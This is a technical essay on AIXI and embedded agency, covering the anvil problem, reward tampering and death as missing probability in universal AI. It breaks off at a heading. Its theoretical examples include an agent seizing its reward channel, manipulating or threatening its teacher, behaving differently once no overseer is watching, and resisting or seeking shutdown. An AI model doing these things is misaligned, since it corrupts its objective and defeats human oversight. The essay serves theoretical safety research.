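# AIXI and other agent models that place the agent and its reward channel outside the world

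## What AIXI models and what it leaves outside

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts, receives observations and rewards in return, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in a world it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can carry out the calculations that define AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats it as the best understood account of machine intelligence at its theoretical limit.

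AIXI, like most formal theories of rational choice, assumes that the agent is separate from the world and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. A real machine's camera, memory chips, processor and the wire that carries its reward are all part of the world, and a capable enough machine could reach them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

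### Two machines and two tapes

The model divides time into cycles. In each cycle, the agent emits a symbol, called an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number). The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, written a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Legg and Hutter (2006) describe a very simple environment in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. The agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice, so the best policy is to choose 1 every time.

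Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes). The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The reward is part of what the environment writes, because Hutter expects that people will eventually play the part of the environment and will want to decide what counts as good. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes AIXI's environment with the same arrangement of tapes.

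The notation reflects the same split. Wyeth and Hutter write ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) for the probability that an environment ν produces percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes actions a₁…aₜ. The actions after the double bar are conditions, and ν assigns no probability to them. AIXI's hypotheses therefore cover the percepts it might receive but not the actions it will take.

### Weighing every environment

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so AIXI starts from a very large class of candidates and favours the simple ones. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then halts, on some fixed universal computer. A string of a million ones has a low K, because a short program prints it. No program for a random string is much shorter than the string itself, so its K is about as large as its length. Environments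 have a K as well. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) lists all the Turing machines of a suitable kind, matches each with the probability assignment it generates, and defines an assignment's complexity as the K of its number in the list.

The candidates are semimeasures, which are slightly looser than ordinary probability measures. Under an ordinary measure, the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations add up to the probability of the string. If "01" has probability 0.4, then "010" and "011" together have probability 0.4. Under a semimeasure they can have less, such as 0.3. In symbols, ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xs), where the sum runs over every symbol s that could come next. The definition allows this because some programs stop printing. For example, a program might read one coin flip and print 1 on heads, but on tails run forever without printing anything. It gives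 the first symbol 1 a probability of one half and assigns the other half to no symbol.

AIXI's environments obey the same inequality for percepts, and a percept may not depend on the agent's future actions. Such an environment is usually called a chronological semimeasure. The class contains all the lower semicomputable ones, including every computable environment. Lower semicomputable means that a program can produce lower bounds that converge to the environment's probabilities, though it may be impossible to compute how far off the bounds are at any point.

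In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)) and sum the weighted environments.

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum includes every environment in the class, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Without the actions, the sum is essentially the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences.

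AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. When a percept arrives, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. An environment that gave the percept zero probability gets weight zero. Hutter (2000) also proves that the mixture agrees, up to a constant factor, with a sum over deterministic programs, in which a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). In that version, as Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a program is eliminated as soon as it fails to reproduce the history, and the weights do not otherwise change. For any computable environment, the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities as the history grows.

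### From prediction to action

Prediction alone does not choose a move. Let V(h) stand for the reward that AIXI can expect from history h to the end of its life, provided that it acts as well as possible from there on. Hutter defines it by a recursion:

V(h) = max over a of Σ over e of ξ(e | h, a) · [ reward in e + V(h a e) ]

Here "h a e" is the history after one more action and one more percept, and V is zero after the last cycle. AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum. Written out in full, the formula alternates between a maximum over the next action and an average over the percepts that might follow, until the last cycle. The order matters because the agent sees the first percept before it picks the second action.

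AIXI plans many steps ahead because rewards can come late. In Hutter's example, the agent plays a series of chess games and receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a game it has won without illegal moves. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly. Planning ahead also leads AIXI to explore, because an action whose outcome distinguishes between candidate environments improves later choices. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI therefore needs no added novelty bonus to explore when exploring is useful.

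AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights, which is nearly true by construction. It does not earn the most in every individual environment. Hutter accepts that no universal agent can, in general, raise its average reward to what a fully informed agent would earn.

### A draughts machine with two hypotheses

In one example, a machine plays draughts using a camera that looks down on the board, an arm that moves the men, and a computer in a cabinet beside the table that chooses the moves. When the machine wins a game, a referee presses a button and a cable carries a 1 to the cabinet. In all other cycles, the cable carries a 0. In AIXI's terms, the action is a move, and the percept is a pair of symbols, the board position after the opponent's reply and the 0 or 1.

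Suppose that the machine has two moves left in the game, that each time it can either "advance" or "exchange", and that only two environments are in contention, one with a bold opponent and one with a careful opponent. (AIXI proper never gets down to two candidates, and the numbers are made up.)

| | Bold opponent | Careful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | 1,000 bits | 1,002 bits |
| Starting weight, rescaled | 0.8 | 0.2 |
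| Machine advances: chance that the opponent replies in the centre | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Machine advances, then advances again: chance of reward 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Machine advances, then exchanges: chance of reward 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Machine exchanges first: chance of reward 1, whatever follows | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two bits of difference in program length make the bold opponent four times as heavy as the careful one, hence 0.8 and 0.2.

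Suppose the machine advances and the opponent replies in the centre. The weights become 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Their total, 0.80, was the mixture's probability of a central reply, and dividing by it gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the opponent replies at the edge instead, the products are 0.08 and 0.12, the total is 0.20, and the new weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the careful opponent has the larger weight after a single percept.

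On the second move, after a central reply, advancing again wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and exchanging wins with probability 0.27, so the machine would advance. After an edge reply, advancing wins with probability 0.42 and exchanging with 0.62, so it would exchange. The value of advancing on the first move is the average of the two higher probabilities, weighted by the probability of each reply: 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.78. Exchanging first is worth 0.75, so the machine advances.

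The margin comes entirely from choosing the second move after seeing the reply. If the machine had to fix both moves beforehand, advancing twice would win with probability 0.74 and advancing then exchanging with probability 0.34. Exchanging at once would be better than either, with probability 0.75.

### The player and the character in the game

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the gap between AIXI and a real machine through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. Nothing in the game can change his brain, so he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible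 atom".

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare the action she takes with the ones she doesn't. She is smaller than her surroundings and cannot hold a complete model of them, let alone of every alternative. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve herself, but she can also damage herself or spoil her own goals in the attempt.

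Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they present AIXI as a good theory of Alexei. They say an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of the environment. They caution that these features are connected, since an agent can improve itself because it has parts, for example. They acknowledge using AIXI as a foil, but they want the kind of understanding of Emmy that AIXI already gives them of Alexei.

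The draughts machine is Alexei when described in AIXI's terms, and Emmy when described as the cabinet on the floor next to the table.

### Which changes AIXI can represent

We can locate the boundary between agent and world in any agent model by asking what the modelled world contains, which changes the agent can represent to its own input, memory or computation, and what the agent does as a result.

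AIXI's modelled world contains everything that can affect its percepts. For the draughts machine, that means the board and pieces, the opponent, the referee, the button, the camera and the cable, up to the point where a symbol reaches the agent's input tape. The process that produces the reward is therefore part of the environment, and AIXI can have hypotheses about how it works. One program in the class describes a room where the machine's arm can reach the referee's button, and pressing it produces a reward of 1. In another, a photograph of a winning position held under the camera passes for the board.

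In these cases of input tampering, an action changes the percepts that reach the agent but not the agent itself. AIXI can consider such actions without any extension. If the history leaves enough weight on the program with the reachable button, the recursion assigns value to pressing it as it does to any move, by the reward that follows, and a 1 in every cycle adds up to much more than a 1 for every game won. In 2012, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and wondered whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought it unlikely to hack its own reward system, which he compared to taking drugs, because an early death would leave little reward in the long run. He offered these as guesses about questions that were still mostly unexplored, and the definition of AIXI does not rule the behaviour out.

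AIXI cannot represent internal change, meaning any change to the agent's own code, memory or computation, because the environments in its class only map histories and actions to percepts. The recursion that defines AIXI's choices fixes these internals in advance. It conditions every later choice on the complete history, so memory cannot fail. It uses the same maximum at every later cycle, so the rule for choosing cannot change; as Wyeth and Hutter put it, nothing that happens in the environment overwrites the policy. It also takes the reward straight from the percept, so no hypothesis allows the environment to write a 1 and the agent to read a 0. A loose contact in the cable that turns 1 into 0 belongs to the environment, and AIXI could learn about it. The model cannot describe the same fault inside the processor, after the symbol has arrived.

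The draughts machine shows how this can lead to a wrong move. Suppose that the jolt of advancing a man shakes loose the memory board on which the computer stores the opponent's reply. The machine would then have to choose its second move without knowing the reply, and its best option would be to advance again, winning with probability 0.74. Exchanging first leaves the memory intact and wins with probability 0.75, so the machine should exchange. AIXI advances instead, because it still calculates the probability of winning that way as 0.78. The term V(h a e) includes the reply in its history whatever the arm has done to the computer.

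Some program in the class comes close to the truth by describing a room in which the camera fails and the reply never reaches the machine. AIXI would get the right number from that program, but the program describes a fault in the input, and in the story the camera works. AIXI rules the program out the first time a reply does arrive. The anvil problem is whether AIXI can learn that an anvil dropped on its own head would destroy it, and the answer depends on whether substitutes of this kind are ever good enough.

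Hutter's 2012 list also includes self-improvement, which he expected of the robot because it would help to increase reward. That is plausible for a robot, but self-improvement has no meaning in the formal model. The AIXI agent already has the policy that maximises expected reward under its mixture, and no action can change that policy.

AIXI's objective is a sum of numbers in the agent's percepts, and it does not refer to the environment's states. This makes it difficult to avoid part of the trouble by giving the agent the task itself in place of a reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, defines an environment as a set of states, usually hidden from the agent, a rule that changes the state in response to actions, and a function that turns the current state into a percept. "Game won" may be one of the hidden states, but the objective includes only the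 referee's 1, which reaches the agent in a percept as a sign that it has won.

A designer could replace the number with a letter W, for "won", and have the agent maximise the count of Ws. But the model would still take W as given, as a symbol in a finite alphabet with no physical carrier. On a real table, a physical chain has to carry W, from the arrangement of pieces through an image and a program that recognises a finished game to a voltage in a chip. The modeller can place the first part of that chain in the environment, where the arm may be able to interfere with it. The last part, in which the cabinet's circuits turn a voltage into a W, falls outside the model for the same reason that the reading of the reward does.

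Genewein and colleagues give a different reason why AIXI cannot regard itself as embedded. AIXI is uncomputable, while the environments it considers are computable, so it never appears among its own hypotheses. That obstacle is real, but the problem with the loose memory board does not depend on it. With two hypotheses and two moves, the calculation is simple enough for a pocket calculator, yet it still cannot represent the possibility that the machine forgets.

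## The anvil problem and whether AIXI can learn that it can be destroyed

The anvil problem began as an aside on the blog Overcoming Bias in the late 2000s, when a commenter remarked that enough processor time would let us build a working AI from AIXItl. AIXItl is Hutter's computable relative of AIXI, which searches for proofs to pick the best decision program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the blog, replied that this common claim was false. He wrote that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", because neither can represent the possibility that an outside event could change the structure of its own computation.

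He had criticized AIXI with a different argument in 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He argued that an agent unable to reason about itself would do badly in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players do well by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. The anvil problem is simpler because it doesn't involve a second player.

An early version of the *anvil problem* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, made only the weaker claim that AIXI "would not care" if an anvil was about to drop on its head. Such an agent has no reason to get out of the way or to pick up the anvil.

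### The argument in full

Yudkowsky's comment leaves most of the argument unstated. In full, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that receives actions and returns percepts, and none of them contains the calculation by which AIXI chooses.
2. No hypothesis can therefore describe an event that alters or ends that calculation.
3. When AIXI plans, it assumes that at every later step it will again take the action with the highest expected reward.
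4. If an anvil crushed the processor of a real machine running AIXI, the machine would stop calculating and collect no more reward.
5. Some hypotheses predict a high reward after the anvil falls, and AIXI will sooner or later test them.
6. So AIXI will sooner or later drop the anvil.

The statements about AIXI's hypotheses and planning follow from its definition, and the one about the crushed processor is ordinary physics. The argument's weakest step is the claim that AIXI will test the hypotheses that predict a high reward. AIXI doesn't explore for its own sake. It drops the anvil only if it expects more reward from doing so, including the value of whatever it would learn, than from leaving the anvil alone.

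Rob Bensinger extended the argument in two essays. In the first, he named three symptoms of AIXI's separation from the world. "Immortalism" is the assumption that percepts never stop. "Preference solipsism" means that AIXI values only its own inputs, so it would seize control of its reward channel if it could. The third symptom is that AIXI fails to improve itself, because it cannot represent better hardware as better thinking. The second essay, *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), is a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and Rob, who presents Yudkowsky's case and adds points of his own.

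Rob doesn't say exactly what AIXI would expect to happen after an anvil destroyed it, because that depends on its history. A machine that had only seen a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it. One that had noticed grit on its camera lens might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone. Another might expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob also argues that AIXI will never strongly expect to die, because it favours short programs. A program that reproduces the whole history so far and then stops, or prints a special DEATH symbol for ever, needs extra bits for that final instruction. Nothing in the history has required the instruction, so at least one shorter program reproduces the same history and carries on as before.

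### What the anvil is worth

AIXI may be unable to represent its own destruction and still predict what matters about it. Consider a program that simulates the room as usual until an anvil lands on the cabinet, then returns a black image and a reward of 0 for ever. That program is computable, so it belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. An endless run of zeros adds up to the same total reward as no percepts at all. One of the AIXI researchers whose anonymous comments Bensinger published made much the same point, seeing no real distinction between the end of observation and a fixed observation of "black" with a fixed reward. (AIXI's class also includes programs that stop printing, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter treat the probability that then goes missing as death.)

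The choice therefore depends on how much weight such programs have. Suppose ten steps remain and the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. If the machine drops the anvil, it receives 1 per step if percepts continue and 0 if they stop. When the probability that they continue is 0.9, dropping the anvil has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the machine drops it. At a probability of 0.4, the expected reward falls to 4, and the machine takes the safe action instead. The two actions are equally good at a probability of 0.5.

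This example favours Yudkowsky's position because it assumes that the machine's income doubles if percepts continue. Rob's argument about program length instead supports the prediction that everything goes on as before. The next table adds that prediction, using invented program lengths.

| After the anvil falls | Extra program length | Relative weight | Reward over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes on as before | 0 bits | 1 | 5 |
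| Reward rises to 1 a step | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Reward is 0 for ever | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 |

The weighted average is about 5.004, so AIXI would drop the anvil for an expected gain of 0.004. If we swap the two program lengths, so that the zeros need 10 extra bits and the higher reward needs 12, the average falls to about 4.996 and AIXI doesn't drop the anvil. The heavily weighted program at the top of the table gives both actions the same value, so the choice depends only on whether "reward rises" is a shorter addition to the program than "reward stops".

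Neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger shows that AIXI would have a reason to drop an anvil on itself. Bensinger compares death with more of the same, which gives AIXI no reason to pick up an anvil. His comparison supports something close to the wiki's early wording, that AIXI would hardly care either way. Such indifference would still be dangerous in a machine that works near heavy objects, but it differs from Yudkowsky's prediction.

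The machine's current income matters too. If the safe action pays r a step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the anvil offers a possible gain of 1 − r a step and a possible loss of r. AIXI drops it only if

(weight of "reward rises") × (1 − r) > (weight of "reward is 0 for ever") × r

At r = 0.9, the program with the higher reward determines AIXI's choice only if it has more than nine times the weight of the program with the zeros. At r = 0.1, it needs only slightly more than one ninth of that program's weight. So an AIXI would be fairly cautious around anvils if it already earns nearly the maximum reward, and reckless if it earns little.

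### What evidence could move the weights

Under Bayes' rule, the relative weight of two programs changes only when AIXI observes something they predicted differently. The programs in the table make the same predictions until an anvil falls, so their relative weights remain those set by their lengths, however long the machine watches the room. Once the anvil falls, it is too late for the machine to learn from the result.

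Evidence can still work indirectly, by changing which program is the shortest. Suppose the draughts machine has several cameras, and heavy objects have crushed some of them. Each crushed camera's picture went black and stayed black. The referee has also cut the reward cable a few times, and the reward stayed at 0 until he repaired it. The shortest program that fits this history probably contains a general rule that broken equipment delivers nothing. To predict that rewards will continue after an anvil has crushed the cabinet and everything attached to it, a program would need the same rule plus an exception, so the prediction of survival now takes extra bits and gets less weight.

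Xia makes a similar point with numbers. An agent that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should give a high probability to 2, followed by zeros forever. Rob replies that an agent's life up to the cliff edge won't look like a countdown. It will have complicated ups and downs, in which every run of zeros has so far given way to a 1 and every punishment has ended. He argues that if the toaster burned and cut us in implausible ways one morning, we wouldn't conclude that the next attempt to make toast would end the universe.

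Rob's description fits a machine with a single body that has always survived intact, but it doesn't fit every machine. In the discussion below Bensinger's essay, a reader called itaibn0 imagined an AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Whenever one is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. If its reward also shrinks with each loss, its history resembles a countdown, and a short program would extend the pattern to the last machine. I see nothing in AIXI's definition that would prevent it from making that prediction.

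Bensinger wrote in the same discussion that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

### Rewards that fall near danger

Xia proposes a remedy based on Hutter's picture of a human teacher who controls the reward. The teacher lowers the reward a little as the machine starts to lift the anvil or wanders towards a volcano. AIXI doesn't need to understand death to avoid actions that lower its reward. It is also very good at extending patterns, so after its reward has fallen near eight dangers, it should recognise a ninth.

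In the example with the table, a penalty of only 0.01 for lifting the anvil would outweigh the expected gain of 0.004 from dropping it.

Rob replies that some jobs require the machine to work close to danger. A robot that rescues climbers has to work at the cliff edge, where one wrong movement is fatal and there is no gradual warning. He adds that the teacher can mark only the dangers they recognise. If a threat is unusual enough, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will notice it and no penalty will follow.

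He adds that small penalties near the edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. Xia suggests penalties that grow without limit as the machine approaches, but then very unlikely hypotheses with unlimited stakes would dominate every decision. A penalty equal to all the reward the machine could otherwise earn avoids the infinity, though the machine might then base everything it does on avoiding that penalty. This worry seems overstated, because penalties have to be enormous only if AIXI gives substantial weight to the large reward. A program that contains such a reward gets less weight because it needs extra bits to reverse the trend set by the penalties.

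Rob's best answer is that AIXI can observe the teacher's hand moving towards the button before each penalty, and infer that there will be no penalties when the teacher has left the room. This inference is correct, and once the machine is alone, its calculation no longer includes the deduction of 0.01, leaving the gain of 0.004.

Lessons from real damage would last longer than lessons from a teacher's penalties. Xia proposes a long course of barely safe hardware changes, such as putting a magnet on a fuse to slow the right arm. These lessons would hold whether or not anyone is watching, but they don't extend easily to the machine's memory. If tampering with its memory makes the machine forget that it tampered, the punishment teaches it nothing. Shaped rewards can keep AIXI away from dangers that a teacher foresees and supervises, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies to unsupervised machines,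 unforeseen dangers and damage that erases the machine's record of it.

### Mistakes that no learner can undo

Another reply is that AIXI's separation from the world has little to do with the problem. A machine might face two identical switches, one that cuts its power for good and one that starts a lifetime of high reward. The fatal switch is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another. Even if the machine perfectly understood its own circuits, nothing it could observe beforehand would tell it which world it was in. Any rule that always picks the same switch is fatal in one of the worlds, and a coin toss is fatal half the time in both.

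Theorists call an environment non-ergodic if some mistakes in it are permanent. In his comment, Yudkowsky also objected that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent always gets a chance to recover what it has lost. Some theorems about how well AIXI learns do assume this, but the definition of AIXI does not. AIXI can weigh an environment with permanent traps like any other, though the guarantees from those theorems don't hold there.

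People need protection from permanent mistakes too. Rob Bensinger cited the fact that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads as evidence that better reasoning is possible. A reader called Cyan replied that his children would have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger accepted the point and said that an agent that can model itself as part of the world may still need other things, such as plenty of representative data.

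This reply defeats the objection that AIXI is at fault simply because it might drop its first anvil, but a narrower objection remains. No living person has experienced death, yet adults expect an anvil to kill them because they have seen what happens to other people and know that they are people too. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob says that AIXI cannot make this inference. It can learn everything about how brains and computers break, but nothing in its definition treats its own calculation as something that can break in the same way.

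Another reader, matheist, tested this by imagining several copies of AIXItl in one room, with mirrors, cameras and access to each other's percepts, and an anvil falling on one of them. A reader called cromulented objected that the other copies' percepts would continue and would only show something new. matheist replied that the shortest program for all the percept streams together might compute them all in the same way. If the crushed copy's stream turned to garbage, that program would predict that the stream of a copy that had watched would also turn to garbage if an anvil fell on it.

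The suggestion is plausible, but nobody in the exchange proved it. AIXI would only need to treat the cameras and cables as alike, which it can do without identifying itself with any machine. Hutter has likewise replied that people who believe in an immaterial soul manage perfectly well. On this evidence, AIXI's inability to represent its own calculation does not by itself prevent it from learning to avoid anvils.

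Destruction is a relatively easy case because no choices remain afterwards. An agent that predicts endless zeros can make the right decision even though its prediction misdescribes what happens. If the anvil only dents the processor, the machine keeps choosing, perhaps badly, and a program that predicts the percepts correctly must somehow reproduce the effects of those bad choices. Rob warns Xia against fixating on the anvil because he wants an agent that can reason about any change to its architecture.

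### Knowledge that engineers build in

Engineers can change a machine's prior before starting it. Xia suggests deleting every hypothesis in which a reward above the minimum follows a reliable sign of imminent death, then rescaling the weights of the rest. In the example with ten steps, this would cut the probability of continued reward after the anvil to 0, so the expected reward from choosing the anvil would also be 0.

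Rob objects to the phrase "reliable sign". AIXI's hypotheses are about percepts, so the engineers would have to list every sequence of camera images that a machine might see just before its destruction. Xia then proposes representing death with a DEATH symbol that only more DEATH symbols can follow, or with programs that halt. Both are easy to define, but Rob answers with his earlier point that AIXI will prefer a shorter program in which neither happens.

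That answer depends on the choice of universal computer, which determines how long each program is. An engineer can choose one on which the rule "a crushed cabinet returns nothing" has a very short code. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much such choices can affect Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. If the score uses a different universal prior from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

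The paper also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. This includes a policy in which the agent drops an anvil on itself at the first step. The engineers therefore have one less reason to leave the prior alone, since no version of it is uniquely correct. Pareto optimality is also not evidence that AIXI would be careful.

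Xia's most elaborate proposal is to start the machine in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Rob doubts that this false belief would affect only how the machine behaves around anvils. It might make the machine afraid of harmless things too, and a good learner might eventually work out that the engineers had staged the experience.

A true belief would be safer, and the natural one to build in is that the machine receives no reward once certain physical parts have broken. This belief is hard to specify because AIXI assumes no particular laws of physics, and the programs it uses to model the world need not contain anything that corresponds to a processor. Engineers can describe how a crushed cabinet looks to a camera, which may protect the machine from anvils but not from a fault that no camera shows, such as a slow leak of coolant onto the memory board.

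## Death as missing probability

AIXI can avoid an anvil by predicting endless zeros, without any notion of its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter added such a notion in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by treating the probability that goes missing when programs stop printing as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step.

No algorithm can sort the programs that print forever from those that don't, so a class that a machine can list has to include both. The programs that stop are in the class for this reason, not to model death.

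Suppose that the draughts machine is about to advance a man. Its mixture gives a probability of 0.6 to percepts with a reply in the centre and 0.3 to percepts with a reply at the edge. The remaining 0.1 goes to nothing. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the shortfall is

L(h a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h a)

where the sum runs over every percept e. Martin, Everitt and Hutter say that the agent dies at a step if the environment returns no percept, which happens with probability L. The name suits the formalism, because without a percept the policy has nothing to respond to and the cycle stops. The definition is also very general. However the risk of death depends on the history, some semimeasure has exactly those shortfalls.

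### An implicit reward of zero

Another way to model death is as a state the agent can never leave. Martin, Everitt and Hutter show how to turn any environment with missing probability into one with such a state. They add a death percept, which carries a reward of 0, and give it the missing probability. Once it appears, it repeats for ever, whatever the agent does. In the example, the central reply keeps its probability of 0.6, the edge reply keeps its 0.3, and the death percept gets the remaining 0.1.

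They then prove that every policy has the same value in both environments. Futures without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both, and the death percept adds no reward. AIXI therefore acts as if death were a state with reward 0, although its definition includes no such state. They conclude that an agent can reason well about death without representing it explicitly.

The theorem also limits what the new reading can add to AIXI's choices, because AIXI could already predict endless zeros.

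All this assumes that the agent's value includes rewards it collects before the end. The recursion for V(h) includes them, but Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards in futures that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) illustrates the difference with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and then nothing more, but the environment continues for ever. Under the 2005 definition, the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter prefer the recursion mainly because it makes AIXI easier to approximate, and they decline to debate whether a real environment could end.

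### Why the reward scale matters

Adding the same number to every reward a learning agent receives usually does not change which policy is best, because every policy gains or loses the same total if percepts are certain to continue. When there is missing probability, the addition can change which policy is best, because an agent that has died receives no further rewards to which the number could be added.

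Suppose that ten steps remain and the draughts machine earns 0.5 at each of them. The designer then subtracts 1 from every reward.

| | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine lives for ten steps | 5 | −5 |
| Percepts end at once | 0 | 0 |
| The machine enters an explicit death state, whose reward shifts too | 0 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the machine prefers to live. After the change, living gives it a reward of −5 and an end to its percepts still counts as 0, so it prefers death. If the model had contained an explicit death state and the designer had lowered that state's reward too, death would have given −10 and the machine would still have chosen to live.

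Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove the general versions for AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, AIμ never takes an action certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and an action certain to kill it at once is available, AIμ takes it.

The reward scale can change an agent's decisions even when every reward stays positive. Without discounting, adding c to each reward raises a policy's value by c times the number of percepts the agent can expect to receive under it. For example, over ten steps, a safe move that brings 0.5 a step is worth 5. A risky move that ends the agent's percepts immediately with probability 0.3 and otherwise brings 0.8 a step is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the agent takes the risk. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the risky move is worth 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 and the safe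 move 15. The agent now chooses the safe move, although the designer added no penalty for danger.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter suggest that this could help with the shutdown problem, the worry that a capable agent will resist being switched off. An agent with negative rewards would look for a way to end itself, and would succeed once it became competent enough. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't require engineers to write down a condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent might get round. They admit that an agent bent on its own destruction is itself dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to do so is a hard design problem.

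The theorem is also limited to agents that know which action ends their percepts. AIXI would have to guess, and it learns about death in an unusual way.

### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI's estimate of its chance of death is the average shortfall of all its environments, weighted by its current beliefs. Whenever it survives a step, environments that assigned some risk of death to that step lose weight to those that assigned none. AIXI can never observe evidence for the risk, because the only such evidence would be its own death.

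Martin, Everitt and Hutter pair each risky environment with a safe twin. They construct the twin by dividing the probabilities of the possible percepts by their total, which is called Solomonoff normalisation. In the draughts example, 0.6 and 0.3 become two thirds and one third. They prove that the weight of the risky environment relative to its twin never rises, and that it falls each time AIXI survives a step that carried a risk of death.

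Suppose the machine considers only two environments. In the risky one, each cycle has a 0.1 chance of being the last. The safe one is identical except that it has no such chance. The machine starts with a weight of 0.8 on the risky environment and 0.2 on the safe one.

| Steps survived | Weight of the risky environment | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
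| 10 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

If the risky environment is the true one, the real chance of death is still 0.1 at step 50, fifty times the machine's estimate.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter find this counterintuitive and call it an observation selection effect, since AIXI sees only histories in which it is alive. But the inference is sound. If 800 of a thousand such machines are in the risky environment and 200 are in the safe one, then after fifty steps about four of the 800 are still running, along with all 200 of the others. A survivor is therefore right to put its chance of being in the risky environment at 2 per cent. The problem is the starting weights. AIXI gives the safe environment its weight because a program for it is not much longer than one for the risky environment, regardless of how often machines break.

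The paper also proves that for AIXI, whose prior is based on program length, the estimated chance of death along the path it actually takes tends to zero over time in any computable environment, safe or risky. A very old AIXI's estimate therefore does not indicate how dangerous its life has been. This is less alarming for large risks, because hardly any machine would live long enough to be so wrong. Under a constant risk of 0.1 per step, about one in 200 reaches step 50.

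AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. In the paper's example, one action is safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. An AIXI that starts out believing in the cliff never jumps. The risky environment and its safe counterpart make the same predictions about the safe action, so their relative weights don't change and AIXI keeps believing in the cliff. It loses that belief only by taking risks and surviving them. The same holds for the proposed tripwire, since each failed attempt at self-destruction would make AIXI more confident that the method doesn't work.

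### Missing probability as ignorance

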